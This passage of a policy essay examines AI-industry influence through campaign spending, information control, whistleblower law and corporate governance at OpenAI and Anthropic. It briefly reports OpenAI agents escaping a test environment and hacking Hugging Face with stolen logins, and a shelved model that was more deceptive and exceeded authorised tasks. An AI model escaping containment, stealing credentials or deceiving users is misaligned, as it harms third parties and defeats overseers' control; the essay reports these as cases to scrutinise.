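The industries mostly supported Republicans in the competitive races, and Republicans lost badly in 2026. According to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, Democrats won both houses of Congress and took at least seven Republican Senate seats. In Kansas, they won their first Senate race since 1932. White found that AI groups had spent only $81,000 to help the Republican there, so a backlash against AI money can hardly explain his defeat.

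Voters also had other reasons to be angry. Ruddock mentions the cost of living, corruption and the conduct of immigration officers, and warns that big races rarely depend on one issue. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters described AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor in their choice of congressional candidate. But people can call several issues crucial, and some of those voters would have chosen the same party anyway.

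Crypto's defeat in Ohio is a particularly poor test of quiet politics. Voters had not become interested in how the government regulates digital currencies. Data centres were prominent in the race, but Brown may have won mainly because he was a familiar Democrat in a Democratic year. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, observes that the country voted just over four points more Democratic than public polls had suggested. Even a campaign that gained Brown's opponent two points might not have saved him.

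A fairer test would compare Republicans who received this money with similar Republicans who did not. If both groups fell short of their polls by the same amount, the money probably had little effect on voters. If those who received it fell further short where data centres were controversial, a backlash would be more plausible. For now, the local ballot measures are better evidence for Culpepper's theory than the congressional races, because party loyalty affected them less.

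Election results also don't show which candidates changed their behaviour beforehand for fear of a well-funded opponent, as Chamon and Kaplan's theory predicts some will. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a prediction that many candidates would find it "easier to say nothing" about AI. But Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Attacking an unpopular data centre is safer than supporting a detailed law on AI companies' liability, however, so the threat of a well-funded opponent may have done more to keep candidates quiet on the subjects that matter most to AI developers.

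White thinks the crypto industry has now lost much of its ability to frighten Congress. That seems likely for politicians who watched Brown win, but safe candidates may still be grateful for money spent on them. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April. A spokesman said in July that the group was building a "deep bench" of allies. Those allies will vote on whether a national law should override state laws, and most voters will not follow its drafting. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes corporate money in politics, reports that a quarter of federal lobbyists now work on AI. Lobbying and drafting resume after an election, when they attract less public attention. Researchers could study whether members whom Leading the Future supported vote differently from similar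 members of the same party.

### Limits on campaign money

The Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours stricter rules on election spending, calculates in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups before the midterms. It proposes better disclosure, real independence between super PACs and candidates, and an end to unlimited spending by companies and billionaires. Congress could pass laws for the first two, but Supreme Court rulings block the third.

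In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed limits on donations to candidates, because a large gift might buy a favour. It rejected limits on what people spend independently, which it regarded as their own political speech. *Citizens United* (2010) extended that protection to companies and unions. A federal appeals court then reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate, neither can a donation to a group that only spends independently. Super PACs have been able to accept donations of any size since.

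Disclosure has stronger legal support, since eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld it. It would also have been useful in 2026. Bot Mutiny, summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group considers this a breach of the disclosure rules. A law could require such companies to name the people who supplied the money. Voters would then know who was paying for an advertisement, though donors could still fund it.

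Stricter rules on independence would address a weakness in the Court's reasoning. Candidates may not discuss strategy with a super PAC, but they can still publish video footage and preferred messages online for it to use. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission also allowed campaigns to coordinate door-to-door canvassing with outside groups. Congress could forbid both practices, but an industry could still attack a candidate's opponent without talking to the candidate.

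To end unlimited spending, reformers would have to persuade the Court to reverse itself or amend the Constitution, which normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In 2024 Maine voters approved a $5,000 limit on donations to super PACs, partly to give the courts a reason to reconsider, but a federal judge blocked it the following year. Campaigners in Montana have proposed that states charter corporations without giving them the power to spend money on politics, an idea that resembles Ciepley's view of incorporation as a public grant.

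Neither the Montana proposal nor reversing *Citizens United* would stop Andreessen, Horowitz or Brockman from spending their own money, because *Buckley* protects spending by individuals. A ban on all outside spending would stop them, but it would also stop unions, activists and the Guardrails Alliance. People who fear the state would add that members of Congress would write the rules for their own challengers, who often need more money than incumbents to become known.

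Public funding avoids most of these objections because it adds money instead of forbidding it. New York City gives candidates who join its scheme up to eight dollars for every dollar they raise in small local donations. The Court permits such voluntary schemes, but in 2011 it struck down an Arizona law that gave publicly funded candidates more money when their opponents or outside groups outspent them. Congress could therefore offer Senate candidates a fixed grant, but it probably could not increase a candidate's grant in response to a super PAC spending $64 million against them.

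## Do large firms control the information needed to judge them?

Voters can't see what a company knows about its products, yet boycotts, lawsuits and regulation all depend on somebody finding out. A company has informational power over these checks if it can hide what it knows, influence the experts and journalists who might discover it, or steer what the public reads and hears.

### What DuPont knew about C8

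In 1951 the chemical company DuPont began using a substance called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. C8 does not break down in nature, and it accumulates in human blood. Outsiders began to learn of the danger only in the early 2000s, after a farming family whose cattle had died sued the company. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents from this lawsuit and later ones to reconstruct what DuPont knew.

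By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that the chemical C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981, after its supplier 3M reported birth defects in rats, DuPont monitored seven pregnant workers. Two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the unit but did not warn the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 its employees quietly sampled local tap water and found C8 in it.

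Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, burn the waste in an incinerator, or carry on as before. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The executives chose to carry on, and production more than doubled. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that anyone consciously decided to harm people, and a memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that long exposure to low levels was not hazardous. But the company avoided learning more. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

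DuPont also made the existing evidence hard to find. A company lawyer held workshops on what not to write down about C8, and executives who received a 1994 memo had to return their numbered copies for shredding. When samples exceeded DuPont's own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, the company raised the guideline to 150. A 1976 act helped DuPont by letting companies keep selling existing chemicals unless the regulator had evidence of a substantial risk, and in practice that evidence had to come from the companies.

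DuPont was also the biggest employer in town and the main advertiser in the local press. Victims said no local journalist would cover the story. One DuPont insider later admitted, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family."

### Why concealment paid

A company that cares only about profit will clean up its pollution if doing so costs less than the penalty it would otherwise expect. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty, and a penalty many years away counts for less because the company can invest the money in the meantime.

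By 2017 DuPont had paid or committed about $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and medical monitoring. However, at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984. Shapira and Zingales therefore value the whole penalty at about $100 million in 1984 money. They value the cost of building and running the incinerator at about $19 million. If *π* is the chance of getting caught, the incinerator was worth buying only if

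*π* × $100 million > $19 million

or, in other words, if executives put the chance above 19%. Giving up C8 would have cost about $1.1 billion in profits, so even certain detection would not have justified it financially. For society the incinerator was a bargain. Shapira and Zingales put the cost of six diseases among 70,000 neighbours at $369 million, and they deliberately estimated low.

Concealment helped DuPont by making detection less likely and by delaying it. Discounted to 1984, a $1 billion penalty due after only five years would have been worth about $630 million, and the incinerator would have paid for itself if the chance of detection had been above 3%. Later payments hardly change the result. In 2023 DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay American water suppliers almost $1.2 billion over C8 and similar chemicals, but that was worth only about $31 million when discounted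 to 1984.

Shapira and Zingales doubt that executives put the chance of punishment as high as 19%, because DuPont was punished only after four unlikely events. The farmers found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's staff had written carelessly in email, which was still new. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the lawyers spent settlement money on a health study with 65,000 participants. If each event had a 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

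This argument understates the risk DuPont faced, because someone could have exposed the company in another way. The farmers' lawyer learned of C8 only because 3M announced it would stop making the chemical, after a 3M employee had reported concerns to the regulator. But the calculation also assumes that an incinerator would have spared DuPont the entire penalty, although the plant had been polluting since 1951. If an incinerator had spared it only half the penalty, the break-even chance would have been 38%.

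Individual executives had even less to fear. By 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired.

### Tobacco and oil

DuPont could keep its secret because hardly anyone else was studying C8. Tobacco companies could not hide the link between smoking and disease, because independent researchers were publishing evidence of it. The companies instead tried to make the public doubt that evidence, even though their own research supported it. As part of this campaign, they published a full-page statement in 448 American newspapers in 1954.

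In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that tobacco companies had broken a civil racketeering law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she imposed only minor sanctions because an appeals court had limited her powers. She ordered the companies to publish corrections, but they appealed, and these did not appear until 2017 and 2018 (American Lung Association, *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*). The order may have done more good by requiring the companies to keep internal documents from lawsuits public for 15 years (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, 2006).

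Secrecy can explain much less of the delay in climate policy than of the delay over C8, because oil companies had less to hide. *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023) found that most of the company's internal forecasts of global warming were accurate, and at least as good as those of academic and government scientists. Supran argues in a Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research release, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), that Exxon's public statements contradicted these forecasts by exaggerating the uncertainty. But governments already had similar forecasts from independent scientists, so Exxon mainly withheld the fact that it agreed with them.

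### Counting capture in the news

A company that cannot keep information secret may try to influence the people who discuss that information. In 2003 a public relations firm proposed that DuPont hire leading scientists, partly to prevent them from advising people who were suing the company.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms, in five categories, by which AI companies may bend rules or public debate in their favour. Direct influence on policy includes lobbying, private meetings and donations. Conflicting involvement covers officials who take industry jobs or own shares in the companies they regulate. Market influence includes setting technical standards and recruiting smaller firms to oppose a law. Elusion of law ranges from ignoring privacy rules to retaliating against whistleblowers. The largest category, epistemic and discourse influence,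 includes paying for research, exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its risks.

The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They selected 75 Reuters articles from the months around negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025. The other 25 came from a collection they had built. They found 249 instances, most often attempts to influence debate, followed by elusion of law. Only 11 articles contained none. About half of the articles included an argument that could justify capture, such as that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or creates red tape (15).

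These figures measure what journalists reported and what readers noticed in the reports, so they exclude any meeting that no reporter heard about. As Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, the figures do not show how much capture occurs or what it achieves. The choice of articles also made a large difference: lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters articles.

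The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, but had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This made the process more careful, but another team might still produce a different list.

Some of the categories include conduct that is not regulatory capture, such as breaking a privacy law. The claim that regulation stifles innovation may serve a company's interests and still be true, and a government that accepts it may have weighed the evidence. The list is most useful as a guide to what investigators should look for. To find out whether a mechanism works, they could compare successive drafts of a law with companies' private requests and see which requests succeeded.

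### Who pays for the research

Many of the outside experts who could correct a company's account of itself have ties to the companies they study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. A tie was apparent from the paper itself in only 20%. Among papers whose academic editor could be identified, about a third had an editor with such a tie.

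A tie does not prove bias, and the definition is broad enough to include someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee. But papers with ties were especially common in research on why people share false news and scarce in research on how platforms behave. Companies might prefer studies that direct attention to users' mistakes, or researchers who study the sharing of false news may need the companies' data more. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right.

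*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that 10% of papers at ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged company funding. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, since researchers do not always acknowledge their funders. About 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers that listed no funding. Companies may pick the best researchers or give them more computing power, so this gap does not show that the money itself attracted the citations.

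Neither study tested whether company money changes what researchers conclude, but medicine has better evidence on this. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and devices were about 27% more likely to report favourable results if the manufacturer sponsored them. Researchers could similarly check whether company-funded AI safety tests produce more favourable conclusions than independent tests of the same models.

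*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues more broadly that AI companies directly influence the evidence about their products, and that demands for more evidence often serve to delay regulation, as they did for tobacco and oil. That danger is real when the company demanding evidence also controls it. But legislators also need evidence to know which risks are serious, so a demand for it is suspicious mainly when the company making it refuses to let outsiders examine what it has.

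### What feeds do to political opinions

A company that owns a social media platform can reach the public without persuading an expert or a journalist. Researchers ran the largest experiments on this with Meta, on its platforms Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. For three months, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed a random group of users their posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the algorithm. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight sets of political attitudes.

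These results, published in 2023, are good evidence against the idea that a few months' exposure to an algorithm will transform people's politics, but weaker evidence about the effect of using a platform for years. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the ordinary algorithm might have had worse effects. Meta also controlled the data. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an outside observer, described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

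Two experiments on X did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds, so they did not need X's permission. After ten days during the 2024 campaign, the 1,256 participants' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Their party loyalty and dislike of opponents did not change.

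People who switched the algorithm off did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching it off. This matters for the Facebook results because turning off an algorithm may have no effect even if turning it on once did.

### What chatbots can do

Conversations with chatbots have shifted opinions more than changes to feeds have. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. In a typical version of the experiment, a conversation of several minutes moved people's agreement with a position by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would move it by about 16 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

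The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate, and about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive version were inaccurate.

Opinions about candidates in a familiar contest were harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects were about 10 points. Most people moved without switching candidates, so a 10-point shift does not mean that one voter in ten changed sides.

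In all these experiments, researchers recruited people to talk about politics with a chatbot that openly argued for one side, which most voters would not choose to do. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. They estimated that a campaign using chatbots would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 using ordinary methods, but would find it harder to reach many voters. The owner of a popular chatbot would not have that difficulty because it already has an audience.

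An owner could also influence opinion without arguing openly. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) asked people to write about subjects such as the death penalty with an AI assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences. When the suggestions favoured one side, the writers' opinions moved towards that side. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not prevent the effect.

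### Have owners used this power?

A small effect can matter if a company reaches enough people. In 2010 Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote that included pictures of friends who had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) estimated that the reminder led about 340,000 more people to vote. Facebook did not target either party's supporters, but a company could show such a reminder only to people likely to vote the way it wanted, and outsiders might never notice.

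The clearest examples of an owner changing a product for political or personal reasons involve Elon Musk. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in 2023 that X's engineers had greatly increased the reach of Musk's posts after he complained that too few people were seeing them. In 2025 the New York Times found that Musk's company xAI had repeatedly changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, and that Grok's answers to many political questions had moved to the right. Some of the changes came after Musk complained about the chatbot's answers.

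These reports show that an owner can and does steer what a product tells people, but they don't establish whether anyone's opinions changed. The experiments measured changes in opinion, but researchers, not owners, wrote the chatbots' instructions. Nobody has yet shown that an owner's changes to a chatbot altered how people voted. Competition offers some protection because users can compare one company's answers with another's, though few will do so unless they suspect a problem.

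### Disclosure and outside access

Lawmakers can require companies to disclose what they know. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes the largest developers publish their safety policies, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Such a rule helps when a company knows something has gone wrong. But, as with the 1976 chemicals law, a company that never studies a danger may have nothing to report.

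Higher penalties might not solve this problem. Shapira and Zingales warn that higher penalties also give a company more reason to hide the evidence. They would rather make secrets harder to keep, for instance by treating missing records about a company's most important risks as evidence against its directors. Courts could also penalise companies for destroying documents.

Outside researchers can look for dangers that a company would rather not study, but they need access to data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers can sometimes work without the company's help, as with Piccardi's browser extension, but no extension could reveal how a company trained a model or the results of its internal tests.

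Researchers should also have to disclose their ties to companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recommends that journals audit past papers and punish authors, reviewers and editors who hide conflicts of interest. It does not recommend separating universities from companies completely, because some data would then be unavailable to anyone outside the companies.

### What the law protects

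Many people inside DuPont knew about C8, and any of them could have shortened the delay that made concealment profitable. Reporting a problem to a manager works well if the problem costs the company money, as theft does, but if the company profits from the problem, somebody usually has to tell an outsider.

American law protects whistleblowers in some industries and situations but not others. Someone who reports securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission is protected from retaliation, and can receive 10% to 30% of the penalty if it exceeds $1 million. People who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. Shapira and Zingales want a similar right for people who expose pollution. This right would work even if the regulator were slow or captured, but it could also attract weak claims from people hoping for a reward.

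Since January 2026, California has forbidden frontier AI developers to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the state's AI law. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

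Journalists and private evaluators are not on that list. An older, general California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a public agency or a superior, but it may not cover reports of practices that are dangerous but legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would create federal protection for people who report dangers from AI. In the EU, a general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In some circumstances it also protects people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act.

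Companies can also use contracts to discourage staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. METR published its report in late August.

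OpenAI said the dismissals were a response to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

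Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has good reasons to control information that could help someone steal or misuse its models, and an employee with sincere concerns can still break a reasonable rule. But OpenAI has not publicly explained what the three disclosed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the rule was reasonable or the punishment proportionate. The dismissals may also make other employees more guarded with evaluators, whatever OpenAI intended. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about them had already discouraged open disagreement.

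California's AI law might not protect the three researchers, even if it applies to them. As safety researchers, they may have held the kind of job it covers, but METR, the outside evaluator, is not a public authority. They would probably have to show that OpenAI dismissed them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to one of the recipients the law lists. The law does not always protect ordinary disagreements about safety or frank conversations with an evaluator, even though outside oversight depends on both.

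The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors work inside the company. California's law requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to let any in, so under that law, keeping the promise is up to OpenAI.

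## Can AI companies bind themselves?

Many of the promises AI companies make to limit their own power are as easy to break as OpenAI's promise to admit outside safety monitors. A promise binds a company only if someone else can enforce it and has a reason to. A bank that lends money to a company can sue for repayment, and will want to. When a company promises to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, it is less clear who would sue or what they would gain.

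OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting this duty. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, an investor with about 24,000 shares could sue. But most people who buy shares want profits, and are unlikely to sue directors for putting profit ahead of the public purpose.

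Public benefit corporation status is more useful to directors who want to turn money down. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives the example of Twitter. Its directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public as well as the price. But they would not have had to refuse, and a company can give up the status. Musk's own AI company, xAI, started as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and had stopped being one by May 2024. CNBC reported the change more than a year later.

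### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI once had a stronger safeguard. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors had no duty to investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later he was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. Nearly all of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, had offered them jobs. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. The directors explained so little about their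 decision that outsiders had no good reason to take their side.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later concluded that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not over safety concerns. The crisis therefore tested whether a board could remove a popular chief executive. Nobody knows whether the staff would have rebelled if the board had stopped a model that many of them also considered dangerous.

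### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted several conditions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's safety standards. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

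These conditions give OpenAI an enforcer that the old structure lacked in practice. An attorney general can take a charity to court and holds no shares that could lose value as a result. Private enforcement has been less successful. Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

But an attorney general can act only on what she knows. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can't easily judge how well OpenAI is governed, because it has to publish so little. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on it. In September 2026 the foundation appointed another director, Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote. Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model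 is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in.

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried doubts that the new directors are more constrained than those of 2023. He told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board. If the conditions make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he also would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax them.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

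Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to elect four of its seven directors. One of the trust's five seats was vacant at the time of the share sale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the trustees as Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

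Anthropic's trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves, after notifying the nominating committee of the company's board (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to run that committee. Because the trust controls its board, Anthropic is exempt, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

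*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy. They influence it by choosing directors and giving advice. Under the charter in force before the share sale, Anthropic also had to notify them before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. In the blog post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) presumes that this notice gave the trust's directors a chance to prevent those steps.

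The other three directors depend on the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. A company formed by seven of the founders holds the share, and any four of them can decide how it votes. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but they would still have 50.1% of the votes afterwards. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

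### Who can remove the guardians?

Before the share sale, a large majority of Anthropic's shareholders could abolish the trust. The essay *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that the company had not published the details, so nobody could tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, regard this "kill switch" as a strength. They studied companies that let self-appointed guardians overrule investors for the sake of a mission. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. In response, American states sold almost $1 billion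 of their pension funds' Unilever holdings. The next year Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors who distrusted Altman left him in charge and lost their own seats. They argue that guardians will be more careful if they know investors can remove them.

Two failures are not much evidence, and trustees who always backed down would be no use in the situation for which Anthropic created the trust. The share sale has also changed who can overrule them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can do so. Anthropic's employees have special shares that let them vote on a few matters. If his reading is right, the trustees now have less to fear from investors and more to fear from the people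 they are supposed to supervise.

If the trust's four directors voted to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the other three directors could not outvote them. But the founders could ask the staff to help overrule the trust or to threaten to leave with them, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. The trust would be stronger if some of the staff agreed with it and if it could explain its reasons in public. In early October the agreement that governs the trust was still secret, according to loops, who urged Anthropic to publish it. Employees and the public can't defend the trust in a crisis unless they already know its powers.

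### Founder control at Meta and Musk's companies

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. In 2025 he owned about 13% of the company and had about 61% of the votes. Meta has nothing like Anthropic's trust, so he can replace any director who opposes him. Its directors also have no legal duty to put the public first. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that they should consider the damage Meta does to the wider economy, because most investors also own shares in many other companies. A Delaware court dismissed the case.

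Musk held about 42% of the shares in SpaceX, his rocket company, but around 79% of the votes before it bought xAI in February 2026. At Tesla, where each share has one vote, he has demanded more votes. He said he would be uncomfortable building a "robot army" there without strong influence over it. In November 2025, shareholders approved an award that could raise his stake to about a quarter. Earlier that year Tesla, by then incorporated in Texas, began to require anyone suing its directors on the company's behalf to hold at least 3% of its shares, which would be worth $30 billion if the company were valued at $1 trillion.

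Investors have reasons to accept such terms. Since 1980, shares in technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock have outperformed similar shares by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. A founder who can't be removed can ignore a bad quarter and spend money on safety, but he can also cut that spending, and nobody in the company could stop him. Special shares protect a founder's decisions from investors, so whether they benefit the public depends on the founder.

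### Delays that companies chose

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

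OpenAI made a commercial sacrifice by giving up a launch in a competitive market. But customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice. The episode also did not show whether the foundation's committee could block a release that Altman wanted. A better test would be a model that was dangerous to other people but safe and useful for its customers.

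Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is harder to explain by short-term profit. On 30 November, ten days after completing the share sale, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. The founders' control may have made the delay easier to choose, because the new shareholders could not have voted it down.

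The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to make the model safer or harder to steal, benefits the estimate does not measure.

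Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI's policy likewise allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic presented slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do, according to Mowshowitz.

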